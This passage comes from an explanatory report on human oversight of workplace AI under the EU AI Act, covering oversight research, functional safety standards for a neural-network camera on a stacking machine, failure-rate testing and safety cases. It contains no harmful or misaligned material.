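Employers still have little official guidance on what effective oversight means. The Commission published its draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the final version was due by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) note that they are not binding and that separate guidelines will cover the requirements. Those separate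 guidelines will cover Articles 14 and 26, but the law sets no date for them.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have been preparing EN 18229-1, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The wider framework it belongs to was still in development when Langer, Lazar and Baum discussed it in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Once the Commission has officially referenced such a standard, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. The standard could determine whether providers have to test their systems with real supervisors or only document that they considered those supervisors.

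### Green: rules that people cannot carry out

Ben Green, an American researcher (not the Marc Green who analysed the Uber crash), doubts that better guidance would be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes. Research suggests that people mostly can't, he argues, so the policies do harm. They make a flawed system look acceptable because a person appears to be in control, and they let the vendor and the agency avoid responsibility when it goes wrong.

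Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

His second step fits the AI Act less well than it fits a rule that relies on oversight alone. Human oversight under Article 14 is mainly for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and risk management, have been applied. A provider can't legally excuse an inaccurate planner by pointing to the line manager. Nor can an employer escape the rules by adding a person. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* explains that AI which scores or shortlists applicants counts as high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. The EU's data protection law creates a worse incentive. Its right to avoid automated decisions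 covers only those based solely on automated processing, so an employer can try to get around it by having someone approve each decision.

The first step of Green's argument is harder to answer, because the Act assumes that a suitably equipped person can oversee the system. If that assumption is wrong, all the protection has to come from the Act's other requirements, and the supervisor only reassures people and gives them someone to blame.

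### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The EU's Joint Research Centre tested this assumption for discrimination in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, among other information, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both.

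In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly gave 477 of them recommendations from a generic model and 474 recommendations from a fair one, while 460 decided without AI. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose performed well or repaid more.

| Group | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
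| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. This result is a problem for Article 14, because they had most of what its fourth paragraph calls for. They knew which characteristics were important in the AI's recommendations, saw how each one affected an applicant's grade, and could reject any recommendation. The researchers had also told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

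Even when the AI clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, so blind obedience does not explain the result. Their overrides must have blocked much of the generic AI's discrimination, since anyone who always followed it would have favoured men far more strongly. But they overrode the fair AI just as readily, partly to suit their own preferences, and so lost much of the benefit of good advice. Most would have earned significantly more by following either system.

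The experiment has limits as a test of the law. The researchers paid the professionals for picking good performers, not for fairness, and did not make them responsible for preventing discrimination. The generic models were also more accurate by the researchers' measure, so the professionals had a financial reason to follow them. But real employers create similar conflicts. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

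The European Commission's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Its experiment supports this well but is weaker evidence about physical safety. A bias toward men appears only across many choices, since choosing a man over a woman in one pair is not visibly wrong. A supervisor has a better chance of catching an assignment that leaves a worker four hours to sleep, because the problem is visible in that assignment alone.

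### Conditions for oversight that works

Sterz and colleagues, whose four conditions for effective oversight came up earlier, offer a way to tell when Green is right. If a supervisor lacks any of the four, oversight is likely to fail. The Act covers the conditions unevenly:

| Condition | Where the Act addresses it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | Override and stop (Article 14), authority (Article 26) | Whether there is time to act and a workable alternative |
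| Enough knowledge | Limits and interpretation (Article 14), competence and training (Article 26) | How much the supervisor must understand |
| Command of one's own faculties | Awareness of automation bias (Article 14), "necessary support" (Article 26) | Workload, shift length and breaks |
| Motivation to do the job properly | Nothing specific | Targets that reward quick approval |

Directive 89/391/EEC fills part of the third gap, because it requires employers to assess every worker's workload, including the supervisor's. The fourth gap may be the most serious for the shift planner. A line manager whose bonus depends on low staffing costs has a reason to approve a cheap plan with short rests, even if they understand the software well.

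Gaube and colleagues agree with Green that oversight can become symbolic and create an illusion of control. In response, they define oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. It can do this in three ways. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits, as Uber expected its test drivers to do. In error detection, the person finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In "synergy", the person and the system together perform better than either alone.

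They add a third layer to real-time oversight and systemic oversight by developers, in which compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties and can demand that developers retrain the system. A developer of the shift planner could notice that most short rests go to people who never decline shifts, a pattern that the line manager would probably miss. The Joint Research Centre's results also favour such layers, because someone has to look at many choices to detect bias that no single choice reveals.

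The framework includes a template for recording who does what. When the researchers applied it to a hiring system, they found two official overseers whose roles were so unclear that each might leave a problem to the other. Spotting this confusion is useful, but the researchers tried the template on four example cases without measuring whether it reduced harm, so it does not yet meet Green's demand for evidence.

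### Why a checklist is not enough

An auditor could turn Article 14 into a list of questions. Langer and colleagues give examples such as whether there is a stop button, whether the supervisor has had adequate training, and whether they have been made aware of their tendency to trust AI too much. Such a list takes little effort to use and can reveal that oversight will fail, for example because the supervisor has no way to stop the system, but it can't show that oversight works. Every answer could still be "yes" for a line manager who approves 2,000 assignments in ten minutes. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a firm can always argue afterwards that it was the best one possible.

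The alternative is to watch real supervisors at work and count what they catch. What the test should measure depends on which kind of oversight the employer relies on:

| Type of oversight | What a test would measure |
|---|---|
| Handover | How often, and how quickly, the supervisor regains control after a failure |
| Error detection | The share of wrong outputs the supervisor catches, and the share of right ones they wrongly override |
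| Synergy | The errors made by the two together, by the system alone and by the person alone |

Suppose one in 200 of the shift planner's assignments is unsafe for a reason no automatic rule catches, such as heavy picking for someone just back from a back injury. That makes 10 unsafe assignments a week, so it takes five weeks to collect 50. If the line manager catches 40 of them, the measured catch rate is 80 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 percent. If the line manager also changes 1 percent of the safe assignments, that adds about 100 unnecessary changes over the five weeks, some of which could create new problems.

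People catch frequent errors more easily than rare ones, so planting one unsafe assignment in every ten would probably make the test result too favourable. It would save time, since the 50 cases would fit into 500 assignments, a quarter of one week's plan. A test on a quiet morning would probably also give too favourable a result. An informative test has to include a normal workload and the last hour of a shift. It should also record how tired and stressed the supervisor is, because the employer has to protect supervisors too.

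Such tests are expensive and need people who know how to run experiments. Langer and colleagues worry about the burden on small firms, and about requirements with no agreed right answer, such as fairness. They suggest using a checklist first and adding a test where the results are unclear. This would save money, but it could pass a line manager who has every document in order but no time to read the plans. It seems safer to require a test wherever a missed error could seriously injure someone.

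Providers could share the cost by testing one planner with supervisors from several customers. Each employer would still have to check that its own conditions are similar to those in the test. A line manager who catches 80 percent of unsafe assignments in one warehouse may catch far fewer after taking on two more warehouses, so a larger workload should trigger a new test, as a software update should.

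## Proving an AI safety function safe when nobody fully understands it

Testing a supervisor shows how many of an AI system's failures that person catches. An employer also needs to know how often the system fails, especially where a failure can crush someone before anyone reacts.

Suppose a machine stacks heavy boxes on pallets around the clock. A trained neural network checks images from a camera above the machine for people, and if it detects someone, a controller stops the machine. The camera system performs a safety function, but its developers can't fully explain how the network tells a person from a pile of boxes, so they need another way to prove that the system is safe enough.

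### Failure rates for parts that wear out

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. When people rely on a safety function many times a day, engineers rate it by its dangerous failures per hour. A failure counts as dangerous if it leaves the machine running when it should stop, but not if it only stops the machine unnecessarily.

Two standards divide these rates into bands. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 13849, which machine builders use, has five performance levels (PL), from a to e.

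| Dangerous failures must be rarer than | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | no level | PL a |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 1 in about 330,000 hours | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 1 in 1 million hours | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 1 in 10 million hours | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 1 in 100 million hours | SIL 4 | no level |

Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, says in its guidance *Control systems* that anyone who relies on a control system to fail less than once in 100,000 hours must treat it as safety-related. Suppose the risk assessment for the stacking machine calls for SIL 2 or PL d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

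These bands work well for a part such as a relay, a switch that cuts the power. A manufacturer can run thousands of relays until their contacts stick and count the failures. Relays stick at unpredictable times and mostly independently of each other, so adding a second one makes it much less likely that the power stays on. If each fails to open once in 1,000 times, both will fail together about once in a million. Automatic self-tests can also find a stuck relay before anyone needs it.

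TR 5469, a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, discusses how far this approach suits AI. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report separates random hardware failures, like the stuck relay, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause and disappear only when someone changes the design, the manufacturing or the procedures. A network that fails to recognise a man carrying a large sheet of cardboard has a systematic failure. It will probably make the same mistake again, as will every copy of it in other factories. A second camera beside the first, running the same network, adds little protection, and a self-test finds nothing because no part is broken.

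Ordinary software also fails systematically. IEC 61508 deals with this mainly through rules for how engineers develop the software, which get stricter at higher safety integrity levels. Engineers write down what the program must do, then check that each part does it. A neural network has no such specification to check against. With ordinary software, engineers can also add a protective measure for one risk and test it separately. According to TR 5469, extra training images meant to reduce one risk can affect what a network has learned about others. Some functional safety standards forbid the use of AI.

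### 342 years without a failure

Even if nobody can verify the network from the inside, testers can count its failures. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*λT*). To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *λ*, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with that rate would get through it only 5 percent of the time:

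*e*^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln 20 / *λ* ≈ 3 / *λ*

For one failure per million hours, *T* is about 3 million hours, or 342 years on one machine. A thousand machines could finish the test in 125 days, if something else protected people in the meantime. If the network misses one person during the test, the total rises to 4.7 million hours. If the developers then retrain the network to fix the problem, they must start counting again, because the retrained network is a new one.

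Hours are also a poor unit of testing, because the camera can't miss anyone while the floor is empty. If people approach the machine 10 times an hour, the network has to miss fewer than one approach in 10 million, and to show this testers need 30 million approaches without a miss. A test rig that moved a dummy into view every 10 seconds would take nine and a half years to complete them.

Engineers can't shorten testing by counting each image as a separate trial. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 3 million in 28 hours, but successive images of the same person are nearly identical. For the same reason, engineers can't assume that a network that misses a person in one image will detect them in the next, and it may miss the man with the cardboard in every image.

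The calculation also holds only if the test conditions match the conditions of use. Suppose low sun shines through the loading door during 1 percent of approaches, and the network misses one person in 1,000 in that light but nobody otherwise. It would then miss one approach in 100,000 overall, which at 10 approaches an hour is one miss every 10,000 hours, or 100 times the permitted rate. Testing with the door shut would not reveal this, even over 342 years.

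TR 5469 includes the same condition and suggests testing rare but dangerous scenes more often than they occur in real life. This should find more failures, though testers then have to weight the results to estimate the failure rate in normal use. Ten thousand simulated cameras would complete 3 million hours in under two weeks, without anyone having to stand near a moving machine. But the developers have to show that the simulated glare, dust and workwear are realistic, which again takes physical tests.

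### How much a human response counts for

The chemical industry uses layer of protection analysis to decide how much protection a person provides. Analysts estimate how often something will go wrong, then multiply that frequency by each independent safeguard's probability of failure. Suppose a tank would overflow once every 10 years without protection. An automatic valve that fails one time in 100 reduces this to once in 1,000 years. If an operator also responds to an alarm by closing another valve, and fails one time in 10, the tank overflows once in 10,000 years.

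HSE gives the same figure, one failure in ten, as typical for an operator in a well-designed system, and one in 100 as the best anyone may achieve with exceptional care. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies don't count on operators to reduce the risk at all, while others count on them to reduce it by a factor of 100.

The credit also depends on strict conditions in the chemical industry's guidelines, which Bridges (2017) sets out in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*. The response must be independent of whatever caused the problem and of the other safeguards. The operator must be able to complete it in time, the site must show this with drills or another accepted method, and auditors must check the evidence. Bridges, a process safety consultant, wants operators to have more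 than five minutes if they can respond from the control room, and more than ten if they have to go out into the plant.

For safety alarms, HSE adds that the signal must be obvious and distinct from other alarms, and that the response must be simple and always the same. The site must also verify that the operator can handle the workload, a requirement that would have ruled out the flood of alarms at Three Mile Island. According to course slides from Purdue University, analysts should credit the operator only once and should not count training as a separate layer of protection.

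A supervisor might have a stop button and a screen that shows the camera's picture, with a frame around each person the network has detected.

| Condition | Does the supervisor meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear signal | No. When the network misses a person, it raises no alarm. |
| Enough time | No. Someone walking towards the machine reaches it in seconds. |
| Independence | No. Glare or a dirty lens spoils the picture for both the network and the supervisor. |
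| Simple, fixed response | Yes. The supervisor presses stop. |
| Drills | Possible. The employer can move a dummy into view without warning and record the response. |
| Audit | Possible. Someone else can check the records. |

A separate camera for the supervisor would make the supervisor more independent of the AI system, but it would not solve the other two problems. The lack of a signal may be the hardest to solve, because the supervisor has to notice that a frame is missing. In the studies of mammogram readers and programmers described earlier, people caught about 39 percent of the errors that the AI system or automatic checks had not flagged. That reduces the risk by a factor of only 1.6, even though those people had minutes to look.

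Even if a supervisor were credited with the full factor of ten, the developers would still have to show that the network fails less than once in 100,000 hours, which would take 34 years of running one machine without a failure.

A supervisor can also add risk. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't realise the road is icy and takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too cautiously. Similarly, a supervisor who sees nobody on the screen might restart a machine that the network had stopped for good reason.

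People can earn this credit for failures that develop slowly. If dust builds up on the lens over a week and a separate sensor raises an alarm while the picture is still usable, a technician has a clear signal and plenty of time to clean the lens. For sudden uncertainty, Steimers and Schneider suggest that a system could prompt a person to check its prediction, but a robot arm would first have to move to a safe state, which would give the person time to think.

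### Giving the network less to do

Developers can make the proof much easier by relying less on the network. TR 5469 sorts AI by how it affects a safety function, and the camera could fit any of these levels:

| Usage level | Example |
|---|---|
| A1 | The network decides by itself when to stop the machine. |
| A2 | The network looks for faults in the safety system but makes no decisions for it. |
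| B1 and B2 | Engineers use AI only while developing the safety system. |
| C | The network slows the machine early, so another safety device has to act less often. |
| D | The network counts boxes and can't affect the safety system. |

TR 5469 also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of what is needed, but additional methods can supply the rest. For Class III, no known method is sufficient. A deep neural network is likely to be Class II or III, even if the software libraries it runs on are Class I. A Class III network has no recognised route to approval at level A1, so an employer should ask the provider which class it has chosen and why.

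A conventional laser scanner, like the one suggested for the forklift, could take over stopping the machine, which would move the network from A1 to C. The scanner's manufacturer can state a failure rate. The camera covers a longer range and slows the machine when it detects someone, so the scanner has to stop it less often. The employer should choose a scanner that provides enough protection even if the camera misses everyone.

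This reduces output, because the scanner will also stop the machine for an empty trolley, and avoiding such stops may be why the employer wanted a camera. TR 5469 acknowledges that if a simple device limits an AI system too tightly, the system behaves just like the device and there is little point in having the AI.

A second network is a less dependable backup because both networks may miss the same person. If each misses one person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person one time in a million. If they share a tenth of their misses, that rises to one in 10,000. TR 5469 suggests using different development teams, training data and sensors to make shared failures less likely, but someone still has to measure how many remain.

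Restricting the operating conditions can help in two ways. Constant lighting, a blind over the loading door and a fixed set of workwear make it easier to match the tests to real use. A locked gate reduces how often people approach. If they approach once a day instead of 10 times an hour, the network can miss up to about one approach in 42,000 and still meet the target. The test then needs 125,000 approaches instead of 30 million, which the rig with the dummy can complete in about two weeks.

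Developers can also add a monitor that stops or slows the machine when an image looks too different from the training data, for example because steam has filled the hall. These monitors are hard to build because, according to TR 5469, simple limits on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in complex training data, and a network may give a wrong answer with high confidence. False alarms are also a problem. At 30 images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects one image in 100,000 stops the machine about once an hour, and people will soon want to switch it off.

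After an update, the old evidence of safety may no longer apply. TR 5469 recommends planning for updates from the earliest stages of design, including how to tell when it is safe to install one and whether the installation has failed. It restricts networks that keep learning during use to level D. If a provider needs 125 days on 1,000 machines to prove a new version safe but releases an update every three months, it will never finish a proof before the next update. With the scanner in place, the employer mainly has to check after each update that the camera still can't interfere with the scanner.

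TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements that a manufacturer could certify a product against. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, because existing general standards don't fully cover AI in safety-critical systems. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. The latest recorded stage for Part 3, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is a committee draft, which can still change before publication. Its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

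### A safety case for the stacking machine

An employer has to use all this evidence to make a decision about one machine in one hall. Howard and Schulte, in *Exploring Approaches to Keep an AI-Enabled Workplace Safe for Workers*, a 2024 summary of their commentary for NIOSH, note that there is very little detailed guidance on how to do this. They suggest considering a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the forklift's manufacturer could present. Sadowski and Howard (2025), in *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace*, repeat the suggestion and add that safety professionals can use familiar methods to assess how an algorithm changes workers' exposure to hazards, even if they don't know how the algorithm works.

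Here is a short example with invented numbers. The scanner's beam runs at shin height, so it can't detect someone who has climbed onto a pallet, and workers occasionally do this to free a stuck box. The camera has to cover this gap. The main claim is that the scanner and camera together have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours in this hall, with this version of the network. It rests on four smaller claims:

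| Claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner has at most 0.3 dangerous failures per million hours. | Manufacturer's certificate, monthly stopping tests | A failed stopping test |
| The camera system can't disable the scanner or restart the machine. | Wiring plan, tests with false commands from the camera's computer | A new connection between the two |
| Workers climb onto a pallet at most four times a year. | Interviews with all shifts, maintenance records | A fifth climb within a year |
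| The camera misses fewer than one climber in 1,000. | 3,000 staged climbs without a miss, with the machine off, in the site's usual light and workwear | A missed climber, a network update or new workwear |

If there are four climbs a year (8,760 hours) and the network misses one in 1,000, it causes 0.46 dangerous failures per million hours. The scanner adds 0.3, bringing the total to 0.76, which leaves some margin. Because the network protects people only in a rare situation, it now needs 3,000 successful trials instead of 30 million. At two minutes each, the trials take 100 hours.

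The weakest number in this argument is how often workers climb onto a pallet, which has nothing to do with AI. If they actually do it ten times a year, the total rises to 1.44 and the claim fails. A safety officer who knows nothing about neural networks can check the number by asking the night shift. The officer might also point out that a guard rail that prevents climbing would remove the need for the camera's part of the argument.

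Real safety cases for AI are harder to write. Steimers and Schneider observe that existing proposals lack a detailed list of concrete criteria, and suggest deriving the criteria from the known sources of risk. For the camera, that would mean adding claims about dirty lenses, failing hardware and tampering. People who know the workplace would also help. However, Bierbrier and Jetha (2026), in *Integrating occupational health and safety into the artificial intelligence system life cycle*, find that AI developers and users have so far made limited use of occupational safety and health.

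### When the safety case becomes paperwork

The main objection to safety cases is that they can look convincing without making anyone safer. In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. It left 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years.

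A long record without failures can mislead, as the calculation for the stacking machine shows. Thirty failure-free years on one machine running around the clock support a claim of no more than one failure in about 88,000 hours, which isn't enough even for SIL 1.

Something similar happened at Buncefield, an English oil depot where an explosion in 2005 injured more than 40 people, according to a safety bulletin from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers. The bulletin describes a management group that had hired a contractor to write an "aspirational" safety case and never scrutinised it. The group's audits checked the written procedures, but not whether anyone followed them. Staff who couldn't trust the level gauges set an alarm clock to ring when a tank should be nearly full. HSE's *Buncefield response* records that courts later ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines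 and costs.

Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, has a more basic objection. If an employer asks people to argue that a system is safe, they will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. This seems particularly likely when a provider writes the case for its own product and needs it to sell the product. A neural network makes the problem worse because a reviewer can't inspect the network's reasoning for something the writer left out.

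Haddon-Cave wanted to improve safety cases, not abolish them. He proposed calling them "risk cases", keeping them short and easy to understand, and having the people who operate the equipment do much of the work. Defenders can also point out that a checklist is at least as easy to fill in without thinking. A safety case has to connect each piece of evidence to a claim, so a critic can see where the argument depends on a guess. But there seems to be little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, so this advantage is mostly theoretical.

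Employers can guard against the worst of these problems by hiring an independent reviewer to look for flaws in the safety argument, and by giving the reviewer time with the machine and the workers as well as the documents. For the stacking machine, the reviewer could bring cardboard sheets, unfamiliar jackets and a bright lamp, and try to get a dummy past the camera. Someone also needs to be responsible for the column on what would overturn each claim. If the line manager doesn't know that new winter jackets invalidate the camera tests, the machine will keep running at full speed when the jackets arrive.
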